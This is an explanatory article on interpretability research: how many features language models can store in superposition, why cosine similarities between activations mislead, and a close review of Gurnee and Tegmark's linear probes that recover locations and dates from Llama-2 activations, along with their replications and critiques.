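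Suppose there are 4,096 dimensions, at most five features are present at once, and we want an error below 0.5, which is just enough to tell whether a feature is present (1) or absent (0). With a δ of 0.5, the formula allows nearly 20,000 features. Doubling the dimensions to 8,192 raises that to about 550 million. But if ten features can be present at once, even 20,000 features need 16,384 dimensions.

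This guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Usually most of it cancels. If 100 features with a value of 1 are present in 4,096 dimensions and their directions are random, the typical error is only about √100 × 1/64 = 0.16. A real model can probably work despite an occasional large error, so the formula is not an estimate of how many features Llama-2 stores.

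The non-linear method searches all the combinations of features that could have produced an activation and picks the one with the smallest total strength. A single layer of a model can't do this. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe, which is closer to what a layer can do, doesn't substantially improve on linear recovery. They also note that a layer computes only as many readings as it has neurons, so the next layer can't extract an exponential number of features at once, though it can easily access any of them. Interference in the weights between layers is a separate problem. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call it a central issue for anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour in general instead of one example at a time.

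Linear probes can recover features perfectly even when the features' vectors aren't at right angles to each other. Each probe has to be at right angles to the other features' vectors, but it need not point the same way as the vector it detects. For example, if "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), their cosine is 0.71. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while the probe (0, 1) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy".

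Garg and colleagues take this much further by adding the same long vector to a set of nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the added vector has length 3, the cosine between any two of the resulting feature vectors is about 0.9, yet linear probes can still tell the features apart. This arrangement needs long vectors. If all feature and probe vectors have a length of about 1, each probe has to point in almost the same direction as its feature, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular.

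### Why a high cosine can mean very little

Real models seem to have something like the shared vector in that construction. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that activations in the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. In the last layer of GPT-2, even randomly chosen words had an average cosine close to 1. Two words with a cosine of 0.95 in such a layer would be less alike than average.

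To see how subtracting the average activation corrects for this, take four words with invented activations:

- Oslo: (10, 2, 1)
- Bergen: (10, 1, 2)
- fork: (10, −1, −2)
- teaspoon: (10, −2, −1)

All four vectors have a squared length of 105. The dot product of "Oslo" and "Bergen" is 100 + 2 + 2 = 104, so their cosine is 104/105 = 0.99. For "Oslo" and "teaspoon" it is 95/105 = 0.90, which looks nearly as high. The average of the four vectors is (10, 0, 0). Once we subtract it from each vector, "Oslo" is (0, 2, 1) and "Bergen" is (0, 1, 2), with a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8, while "Oslo" and "teaspoon" point in opposite directions.

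The result depends on which words we average. If we averaged only the two cities, we would get (10, 1.5, 1.5), and subtracting it would leave (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5). "Oslo" and "Bergen" would then have a cosine of −1, although the model has not changed. A centred cosine compares two words relative to the average that was subtracted, so researchers need to report which words they averaged.

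Centring also fails when one direction varies much more than the others. Suppose each activation has a fourth entry for word length, −8 for "Oslo" and "fork" and 8 for "Bergen" and "teaspoon". This entry averages zero, so subtracting the average doesn't change it. It varies so much more than the other entries that "Oslo" is closest to "fork". One remedy is to divide each entry by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies.

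| Pair | Raw cosine | Centred | Centred, with word length added | Also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, Bergen | 0.99 | 0.80 | −0.87 | 0.20 |
| Oslo, fork | 0.91 | −0.80 | 0.87 | −0.20 |
| Oslo, teaspoon | 0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Word length can obscure relations between concepts. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for parallelograms like the one for king and queen in Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. Candidate groups such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern were usually far from forming one. At the first layer they examined, the direction along which the differences between words varied most mainly reflected the length of the words' last tokens, so a long word like "Switzerland" can distort the shape. Word frequency can cause the same problem. If rare words share a component, "ferret" and "sextant" will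 look alike because both are rare.

Dividing by standard deviations won't remove a dominant direction that is spread across several entries. Researchers can instead delete the few directions along which the data vary most, or use whitening, which rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which needs labels and keeps the directions that best separate known relations, such as country to capital, from one another. The differences for each relation then formed much tighter clusters, but some of this improvement comes from the method itself, which looks for exactly the directions that make the clusters tight.

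Corrections of this kind don't solve a more basic problem, which is that the same predictions can be compatible with different angles between a model's vectors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this in simple linear models of the kind used to recommend products. With one common training objective, you can stretch or shrink each dimension without affecting the predictions or the objective, and one choice of scaling makes every product similar only to itself, as measured by cosine. Language models are more complicated, and training may constrain them more. Still, it makes sense to check cosines against other evidence, such as human ratings or how often features occur together.

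### Around the Golden Gate Bridge

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the features of Claude 3 Sonnet often form clusters with related meanings. In a summary of this work, Anthropic lists neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, including features for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors, Governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in San Francisco. A feature for "inner conflict" was close to features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22".

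Anthropic concludes that the arrangement at least somewhat matches human notions of similarity. The San Francisco list is closer to what Hill and colleagues called association, since a basketball team isn't similar to a bridge. The neighbours of "inner conflict" are a better example of similarity, since a logical inconsistency and a divided loyalty are both kinds of conflict and rarely appear in the same text.

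The names are also open to doubt. They come from the texts that activate each feature most strongly, but *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. A list of neighbouring names therefore tells us about the strongest examples of each feature, and perhaps not much about its ordinary behaviour. Well-chosen examples also lack a baseline, since we don't know how many sensible connections a reader would find in a list of features that were close together only by chance.

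Li and colleagues call such earlier evidence qualitative, and set out to measure the relationship. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which features were active in each block. One of their measures of how strongly two features go together is the phi coefficient:

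φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁ m₀ n₁ n₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, m₀₀ the number with neither, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers with only one. Under the root, m₁ and m₀ count the blocks with and without the first feature, and n₁ and n₀ do the same for the second. If two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, they would share 10 blocks by chance, and φ would be 0. If they share 50, φ is (50×850 − 50×50)/(100×900) = 0.44.

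They then grouped the features twice, once by how often they were active in the same blocks and once by the cosines between their vectors, and compared the groupings. They used two baselines:

- **Shuffled labels:** the two groupings agreed far better than when Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the cosine-based groups. The difference was 954 standard deviations.
- **Random directions:** a logistic regression could predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its vector, and did so better than when random vectors replaced the real ones. The difference was 74 standard deviations.

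These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with 16,000 features even a fairly weak tendency would be many standard deviations from the baseline. The groups are very broad. With two groups, one is active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group splits into one for chat and parliamentary debates and one for scientific papers.

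In this study, two features are "near" if their vectors have a high cosine similarity, and "related" if they are active in the same few hundred tokens of text. No human raters judged whether the features were similar in meaning. The finding resembles that for static word embeddings, where a word's neighbours are words from the same sort of text.

Li and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with the toy models, in which features that occurred together tended to lie at right angles. One possible explanation is that the space doesn't have enough room for this, so features that belong together lie side by side. Another is that "together" means in the same activation in the toy models, whereas Li and colleagues counted features active anywhere in the same block of text. The features for two chess openings might often be active in the same block but never at the same token.

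Superposition may also have little to do with why related features lie close together. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024) describes a picture in which any set of nearly perpendicular directions will do, so it doesn't matter where each feature lies, except perhaps for the correlations between features. If real features form neighbourhoods, that picture is incomplete. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained why the structure forms. The autoencoder may contribute too, because a longer list of features tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, which we would expect to lie close together.

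The features are also spread unevenly. Li and colleagues measured how much the feature vectors vary along each of 100 perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least varied. If the vectors were spread evenly, the variation would be roughly equal in every direction. It fell roughly as a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. If the law were exact, the hundredth direction would have about a ninth of the variation of the first at layer 12, and about a third at the other two layers. Two unrelated features from an unevenly spread set can have a higher cosine than two random vectors, so random vectors are a lenient baseline for features in the middle of the model.

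If such neighbourhoods reflect something about language, and not just one training run, other models should have them too. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares the token vectors of different models. Vectors with different numbers of dimensions can't be compared directly, but the angles between vectors in one model can be compared with those in another. The study finds that token vectors often have similar orientations relative to one another across models, and that tokens' immediate surroundings are also similar. This is the kind of check that Yao and colleagues asked for, and it gives some evidence that the angles are more than an accident of training. But it covers token vectors, not the activations in the middle of a model, and models built by the same company may share much of their training data.

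### Right angles between concepts

Park and colleagues made more exact claims about angles. They chose their causal inner product so that causally separable concepts, such as gender and language, would be at right angles, and reported that Llama-2's vectors broadly fit this. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, they extended the idea to categories. The vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal", because that step specifies the kind of animal without making it more of an animal. They also reported that categories at the same level, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

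The objection that such right angles appear practically everywhere comes from *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. In a longer version of the criticism, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues replaced the categories with random collections of words, and these formed simplices too. When they replaced Llama-style trained token vectors with random ones, the random vectors had the same right angles and the same simplices for animals after whitening.

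Three points always form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and in thousands of dimensions a handful of points practically never line up. The right angles follow from whitening, which is equivalent to using the causal inner product. After whitening, the vectors have variance 1 along each of d perpendicular directions, so their average squared length is d. The average squared dot product between two of them is also about d. The typical cosine is therefore about √d/d = 1/√d, the same as for random vectors, whatever the original vectors were.

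The relation between a category and its subcategory can arise from nothing as well. Suppose that four words have perpendicular vectors:

- dog: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- cat: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- eagle: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- trout: (0, 0, 0, 1)

If a category's vector is the average of its members (a simpler estimate than the one Park and colleagues use), "animal" is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and "mammal" is (½, ½, 0, 0). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼). Its dot product with "animal" is zero, so the two are exactly perpendicular, even though these vectors contain no information about animals. If we renamed the four words "Tuesday", "teaspoon", "jealousy" and "Oslo", the category made up of "Tuesday" and "teaspoon" would pass the same test.

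Lee and colleagues describe the test with "mammal" and "animal" as a response to the observation that random concepts are nearly perpendicular anyway. In this version, the cosine is close to zero for the real parent category but not for a random vector in its place. Lee and colleagues don't find this convincing. If r is the random vector, the dot product is

(mammal − r)·r = mammal·r − ‖r‖²

The first term is about zero in high dimensions, so the result is about −‖r‖², which can't be zero. If "mammal" and r have the same length, the cosine is about −0.71. The random vector is bound to fail, so its failure isn't evidence that the real category passes for an interesting reason.

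This criticism applies to right angles, and much less to the finding that word pairs such as "king" and "queen" share a direction. Random vectors don't line up, so a high cosine between the vectors connecting the words in two pairs still needs an explanation. For the same reason, the most informative angles between concepts are those clearly different from 90 degrees after suitable centring.

Cosines are also poorly suited to studying hierarchies because they are symmetric, while every eagle is a bird but not every bird is an eagle. Xiong uses an asymmetric score, which first measures how far each concept lies along the directions of many attributes, such as "can fly" and "has feathers". To test whether one concept falls under another, it averages how strongly the first has each attribute, giving more weight to attributes that are prominent in the second. "Eagle" can therefore score highly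 as a kind of "bird" while "bird" scores lower as a kind of "eagle". The hierarchy came from WordNet, a database of English words, but GPT-4o chose the attributes and decided which things had them, so the labels may contain mistakes that the models under test also make.

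## What did Gurnee and Tegmark do, and what did they find?

Gurnee and Tegmark investigated whether language models learn only a large collection of statistics about text, or also a model of the world that the text describes. Their paper came out in October 2023 and appeared the following year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used probes to try to extract a map of the world from the models. The probes could place cities, lakes and buildings on a recognisable map, even ones that were missing from the probes' training data. Similar probes could date people, songs and news stories.

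Researchers had already recovered rough locations from word vectors and small language models. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that these studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. In the study most similar to Gurnee and Tegmark's, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) called the geographic information in their models "limited". But their largest model had 345 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest Llama-2 has about 200 times as many.

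### Six lists of names

The study uses six datasets, with about 187,000 names in total.

| Dataset | Names | Example | The probe predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Caspian Sea | Latitude and longitude |
| US places | 29,997 | Fenway Park | Latitude and longitude |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | Latitude and longitude |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Dante Alighieri | Year of death |
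| Artworks | 31,321 | Stephen King's It | Release date |
| Headlines | 28,389 | Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj | Publication date |

The world places came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark kept a place only if its Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, which they took as a rough sign that a language model might know about it. They applied the same filter to the artworks, which were songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020.

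The US list also includes counties, zip codes and colleges. Thirty-one US counties are named Washington, so Gurnee and Tegmark removed duplicate names unless one place had at least twice the population of the next largest place with that name. The New York list came from the city government and covers schools, churches, bridges and public housing. It also included many buoys, which Gurnee and Tegmark removed.

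For the historical figures, they kept at most 350 people who died in each decade, so that recent centuries wouldn't dominate the list. They chose the most famous, using each person's number in the Wikidata database as an imperfect measure of fame. The headlines are from the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020. To select headlines about datable events, they used only those from the first ten pages of the print edition and from five news desks, and dropped any with a question mark.

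Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge several biases in the world data:

- **Language:** the places come from English Wikipedia, so the list favours English-speaking countries.
- **Types of place:** the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the data than any other country. A probe could therefore learn that stations tend to be in Britain.
- **Names that contain a location:** about a quarter of the entries ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The last token would then have belonged to the state's name, so Gurnee and Tegmark changed the order to "Iowa's Dallas County". This moves "Iowa" away from the last token, but attention can still carry information from it.

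The headlines are also a different kind of test from the rest, because their wording can reveal the date. Anyone who reads "Socially Distanced" can guess that the article is from 2020 without remembering it, whereas knowing when Dante died requires remembering a fact about him.

### From a name to a point on the map

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model and saved the activation at the name's last token after every layer. Each activation has 8,192 numbers in the largest model, Llama-2-70b, and 4,096 in the smallest, Llama-2-7b. They then fitted a ridge regression to the activations from each layer and tested it on the names they had held out, about a fifth of the total.

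Gurnee and Tegmark kept some related names together instead of splitting them all at random. All the buildings of one complex went into the same part of the split, as did all the works of one artist or author. Otherwise, if some of New York University's buildings were in the training data, the probe could locate the others from the university's name.

The world probe was trained on nearly 32,000 places. For the smallest model, it had 4,096 weights per coordinate, so there were about eight places for each weight. The New York probe for the largest model had only about two places per weight, which made overfitting a greater risk.

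For places, the reported R² is the average of the scores for latitude and longitude. The probe treats longitude as a straight scale from −180 to 180, although longitude is circular. Fiji, at about 178 degrees east, and Samoa, at about 172 degrees west, are 10 degrees of longitude apart on a globe but 350 degrees apart on this scale. Few places lie near the 180-degree meridian, so the distortion probably has little effect on the average.

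An error of 500 km matters more on the crowded east coast of the United States than in Siberia, so Gurnee and Tegmark also use "proximity error". This is the share of all the probe's predictions that are closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place is.

Suppose a probe predicts the locations of 1,000 places, and its prediction for Boston is 500 km from the real Boston. If 90 of the 1,000 predicted points are closer than that to the real Boston, the proximity error for Boston is 0.09. If the prediction for Yakutsk, in Siberia, is also 500 km off, but only two predicted points are closer to the real Yakutsk, the proximity error for Yakutsk is 0.002. A perfect prediction scores 0, and random guesses average 0.5.

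### How accurate were the probes?

The table shows the test R² at 60% of the way through each model's layers. "MLP" is a non-linear probe.

| Dataset | 7B linear | 7B MLP | 13B linear | 13B MLP | 70B linear | 70B MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
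| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Artworks | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

R² is based on squared errors, so a probe's typical error is √(1 − R²) times the error from always guessing the average location. Even the R² of 0.911 for world places with the largest model therefore leaves about 30% of that error. For New York, about 80% remains, so the probe is only a fifth better than putting every building at the same point in the middle of the city.

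Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reports errors in kilometres and years from a new run of the experiment on Llama-2-7b. Half of the predicted locations were within about 760 km of the true location, roughly the distance from London to Zurich. This figure covers about 6,000 test places, which were somewhat easier to predict than the others. For historical figures, half of the predictions were within 95 years of the true year of death, in a dataset that spans nearly 2,800 years. So the probes can usually identify which part of a continent a place is in, but not its precise location.

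Accuracy rose steadily over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark say this fits other research on how models recall facts, which found that feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers retrieve information about a subject, typically at the last token of its name.

Barenholtz also fitted probes to the input vector of the last token, before any layer had changed it. In Llama-2-7b, these probes had an R² of 0.49 for latitude, 0.56 for longitude and 0.31 for year of death, compared with 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78 at a later layer. The input vector can provide a clue to a place's location without identifying the place. For example, a place whose name ends in "County" is much more likely to be in the United States than in Japan.

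Larger models did better on all six datasets. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of variation the linear probe left unexplained fell by a quarter for world places and by more than 40% for artworks and headlines. For New York, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.36. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities. They may be right, but the New York result is weak evidence because it is a single improvement from a very low base.

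### What does the non-linear probe tell us?

The non-linear probe is a small neural network:

prediction = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

This network computes 256 weighted sums of the entries of the activation x, applies ReLU to each, and combines the results. For Llama-2-7b, W₁ alone has more than a million weights, compared with 8,192 for the linear probe of latitude and longitude. If latitude depended on the product of two entries of the activation, this network could learn to approximate that relationship, but a linear probe could not.

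The network never improved on the linear probe's R² by more than 0.02. It did worse than the linear probe on New York in all three models, and in the smallest model its R² on headlines was 0.10 lower. Gurnee and Tegmark call this strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable".

The second, weaker claim seems well supported for world places. With the largest model, the linear probe already explains 91% of the variation, so no other probe could add much. The comparison is much less informative for New York. A network of this kind can reproduce any linear formula exactly, because w·x equals ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x). If it does worse than a linear probe on new places, the cause must be overfitting or imperfect training, so we can't tell how well a better non-linear probe would do.

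The comparison doesn't establish the stronger claim that space and time are themselves straight directions. Suppose a model represents three successive years as (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). These points lie on a curve, but the first coordinate gives the year exactly, so a linear probe would have an R² of 1. A non-linear probe couldn't improve on that, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for such curves in Llama-2-7b, again using the artworks and US places.

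The comparison also doesn't rule out that the model represents only which country each place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data.

Non-linear probes sometimes score much higher than linear ones. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) studies models trained on descriptions of the relative positions of nearby places. In one of its tests of absolute position, the non-linear probe scored 0.99 and the linear one 0.68. So a model can hold precise information about location that a linear probe mostly misses, and the small differences between the two kinds of probe in Llama-2 were not inevitable.

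### Changing the prompt

In the main experiment, the model received only a start-of-text marker and the name. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried putting other text before the name or changing how the name was written.

| Change | Effect on R² |
|---|---|
| Asking for the fact, such as the latitude and longitude of the place | Little or none |
| Mentioning that the place is in the US or New York | Little or none |
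| Ten random tokens before the name | Clearly worse |
| The whole name in capitals | Worse, but less so |
| Probing a full stop added after a headline | Clearly better |

Asking for a place's coordinates in the prompt didn't help. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a model to represent location whether or not the prompt asked about it, because location is useful for predicting the text that follows. A sentence about Oslo, for example, may go on to mention Norway, fjords or the cold.

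More surprisingly, the hint about New York made little difference. Many cities have a "City Hall", and the hint could have helped the model identify which one was meant. Either few names in the list were ambiguous in this way, or the model made poor use of the hint.

Capital letters probably interfere with the step in which the model combines the tokens into one meaning. The tokenizer splits "OSLO" differently from "Oslo", and the all-capitals version will have appeared much less often in the training data. The random tokens reduced the probes' performance more, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. They drew a new set of ten for each name, so attention could have added different irrelevant information to each activation. A probe that works well on isolated names may therefore do worse when the same names appear in the middle of a long and varied text, as they normally do.

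The improvement at the full stop agrees with the sentiment experiments, where the model collected information at punctuation marks. Headlines describe events in a whole phrase, so the last word is a poor place to look for a summary. Llama-2's headline scores in the main table may therefore understate how much relevant information the model contains.

### Probes with far fewer weights

As a further check against overfitting, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to a much shorter list of numbers for each activation, its positions along the first principal components of the dataset. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least by how much the activations vary along them. A probe on the first 20 components has only 20 weights for each coordinate it predicts.

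They measured R² and Spearman's rank correlation, and found that the rank correlation rose much faster than R² as they added components. They infer that the model represents space and time prominently enough to appear in the top dozen or so components, but in its own coordinates, and that the probe needs the extra weights to convert these into degrees or years.

To see how this could happen, suppose four places at latitudes 0, 20, 40 and 60 have the positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 along the first component. The order is right, so the rank correlation is 1. A probe that uses only this component can stretch or shift the scale but can't correct the uneven spacing. Its best predictions are 13, 19, 24 and 64, with an R² of 0.78. With more components, the probe could correct the spacing.

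Some of the gap between the rank correlation and R² would appear even if the model's coordinates were evenly spaced. For a fitted linear formula, R² on the training data is the square of the ordinary correlation between predictions and true values, so a correlation of 0.7 gives an R² of 0.49. The rank correlation is usually close to the ordinary one, so it tends to be well above R² when a probe is mediocre. The gap supports Gurnee and Tegmark's explanation only to the extent that it is larger than this.

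Location may account for much less of the variation in activations in ordinary text than it does in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. They computed the principal components from lists that contain only places or only people, and location is one of the main ways in which places differ. Even in these lists, the first several components mostly separated types of entity.

The check does show that the results don't depend on thousands of weights. Barenholtz reports that with 300 components, R² for Llama-2-7b fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for year of death.

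### Do the results hold up in other models?

The results are easy to reproduce, partly because Gurnee and Tegmark released their data and code. Using Llama-2-7b, Barenholtz obtained an R² of 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for year of death, compared with the published 0.88 and 0.79. Garg (2026), a different Garg from the one cited above on storing features, re-ran the New York probe on the same model in *How High Is 0.6?* and got 0.218, compared with 0.219. These runs confirm the calculations, but they use the same lists of names, so any bias in the lists affects them too.

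Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran the world dataset through many other models, including GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. They put each place name in the question "Where is X in the world?" and fitted a ridge regression to the activation at the last token of X. Even tiny models gave a recognisable map, and accuracy rose consistently with size in every family. They usually got the best results from the last layer, whereas accuracy in Gurnee and Tegmark's study levelled off around the middle layers.

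They also tested BERT and similar models, which can use the words on both sides of a token. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, was as accurate as Pythia-1B, which is three times as large. The comparison slightly favours BERT because it could use the words "in the world?" when it processed the name, while Pythia could use only "Where is".

More varied training data did not obviously help. XLM-R, which was trained on text in many languages, did worse than similar models trained mainly on English, and the multilingual mGPT did slightly worse than Pythia models of the same size.

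Larger models usually have longer activations, which give the probe more weights, so their advantage might come from the probe. Godey and colleagues tested this by joining each activation to a copy of itself. Doubling the length this way didn't improve the predictions, and they concluded that length alone doesn't explain the effect of size. But a copy gives a linear probe no new information, so the test was very unlikely to show an improvement. Barenholtz's comparison is better because both probes have the same number of weights. With activations from both models reduced to 300 components, R² for latitude was 0.86 for Llama-2-7b and 0.74 for Pythia-2.8B, although the two models also had different training data.

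*Revealing economic facts* (2025) applies the same kind of linear probe to economic data. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) further trains GPT, Qwen and Gemma models on descriptions of locations in Los Angeles, and finds that this makes coordinates easier to recover from their activations. It uses only non-linear probes, so it isn't evidence about whether the models represent coordinates as straight directions.

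### Where the probes do badly

Godey and colleagues found that the probes were least accurate in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and most accurate around the latitudes of Europe and North America. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent. To measure inequality between countries, Godey and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = Σ |x_i − x_j| / (N Σ x_i)

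Here x_i is the average squared error for country i, N is the number of countries, and the first sum counts each pair of countries once. G is 0 if all countries have the same error and approaches 1 if one country has nearly all the error. G was higher for larger models, and Godey and colleagues conclude that scale can amplify geographic bias.

G measures relative inequality. If a small model has errors of 10 for Norway and 30 for Bolivia, and a large one has errors of 2 and 10, G rises from 20/(2×40) = 0.25 to 8/(2×12) = 0.33, even though both errors are smaller and the gap between them has shrunk from 20 to 8. Whether this counts as more bias depends on whether one cares about the ratio or the gap.

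Gurnee and Tegmark's own results may show something similar. Their average proximity error for world places was 0.071 for both the smallest and the largest Llama-2, although R² was higher for the largest. They averaged the error by country, so a country with ten places counted as much as one with thousands. The larger model may therefore have improved mainly on the countries with the most places in the data.

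Godey and colleagues searched the Pile, the text used to train Pythia, for the source of the bias. They counted how often each country's name occurs in a sample of 3.5 million documents. They didn't count the names of individual places, because a search for the Swiss town of Fully would also find every use of the word "fully". Probes tended to be more accurate for countries with more mentions, but the correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it wasn't statistically significant. A place's population had no correlation with accuracy.

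Some of the bias may come from the probe rather than the model. Among the places that Barenholtz could match to word vectors, 9,614 are in Europe and 2,406 in Africa, so the probe has about four times as many European examples to learn from. Ridge regression also tends to pull uncertain predictions towards the average, which adds the most error for places far from it, such as those in Oceania. To find out how much the model contributes, one could fit the probe to equal numbers of places from each region, but Godey and colleagues used the original split.

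### Commercial models

Outside researchers usually can't see the activations of commercial models, but some companies sell access to embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) tested several of these embedding models without fitting a probe. For latitude, they took two pairs of places from opposite ends of the scale, added up the differences between their vectors, and ranked all the other places by their cosine similarity to the sum. This is essentially the offset method from word2vec.

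For a Google model, they measured the agreement between this ranking and the true one with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. τ was 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude, so about 81% and 90% of pairs were in the right order. A handful of examples is therefore enough to find a rough direction, so the directions in Llama-2 are less likely to be a product of fitting thousands of weights. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, perhaps because it has many replicas, or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

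Feuerstein and colleagues also divided the world's longitudes into three stretches and tested each separately. The stretch from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan had the best ordering, with a τ of 0.848, even though longitude jumps from 180 to −180 along the way. They suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle, but an order within each of three arcs doesn't show that the arcs connect to form one.

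For time, Feuerstein and colleagues tested the method on the State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 and on several years of daily news. It put the speeches in roughly the right order, with a τ of 0.79 for one model and 0.59 for another. On the news, it worked well for dates between the examples that defined the direction, but it did not reliably order earlier or later dates. They conclude that the direction reflects how news topics changed over that period rather than a general scale of time.

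## Did the probes find a map in the model, or could the names and the labels explain it?

Gurnee and Tegmark's world probe learned from the coordinates of nearly 32,000 places, so its accuracy might not come from a map inside Llama-2. The model may supply only the country each place is in, while the probe learns each country's location from the coordinates. The spelling of a name may reveal where the place is. Or the model may have learned only which words appear with which places. Researchers have tested all three explanations, and each accounts for part of the result.

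### A map made of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the first explanation themselves. They expect Llama-2 to have a yes-or-no feature for each country, with directions nearly at right angles to one another. A probe could weight each feature by its country's latitude and add them up, which would place every city at the centre of its country.

Suppose each activation has four entries, for Norway, Japan, Kenya and Chile, with a 1 for the country that a place is in and 0 elsewhere. Oslo and Tromsø then have the same activation, (1, 0, 0, 0), which contains nothing about which of them is further north. If the training places in the four countries have average latitudes of 62, 36, 0 and −34, a probe with a negligible penalty in effect uses the formula

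latitude = 62 × Norway + 36 × Japan + 0 × Kenya − 34 × Chile

| Test place | True latitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | 70 | 62 |
| Oslo | 60 | 62 |
| Sapporo | 43 | 36 |
| Tokyo | 36 | 36 |
| Nairobi | −1 | 0 |
| Mombasa | −4 | 0 |
| Santiago | −33 | −34 |
| Punta Arenas | −53 | −34 |

The R² is 0.96, higher than the 0.91 for world places with Llama-2-70b. A probe could therefore get a high R² on new places from familiar countries even if the model doesn't represent latitude at all.

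### Leaving a country out

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this with block holdouts. They trained a new probe without any places from one country, tested it on that country, and repeated this for the other countries. In the example, if Norway is missing from the training data, the first entry is always 0, so ridge regression gives it a weight of 0. The probe then puts Oslo at the average of the other three countries, which is less than a degree from the equator.

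The table gives the results for Llama-2-70b as proximity errors, where 0 is perfect and random guesses average 0.5.

| Dataset | Block left out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
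| Artworks | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for world places more than doubled, but Gurnee and Tegmark point out that it was still clearly better than random.

Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, though. If places filled a disc evenly and a probe put every missing place at the centre, its proximity error would be about 0.29, because the centre is never very far from anything. By this standard, the probes still seem to know something about missing countries and states, but not about missing boroughs. (The standard is a little harsh for New York, since the average of the other four boroughs is further from the missing one than the middle of the city is.)

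The results for dates held up much better, but these tests were also easier. A missing century has neighbours on both sides, and someone who died in 1505 has a lot in common with someone who died in 1495.

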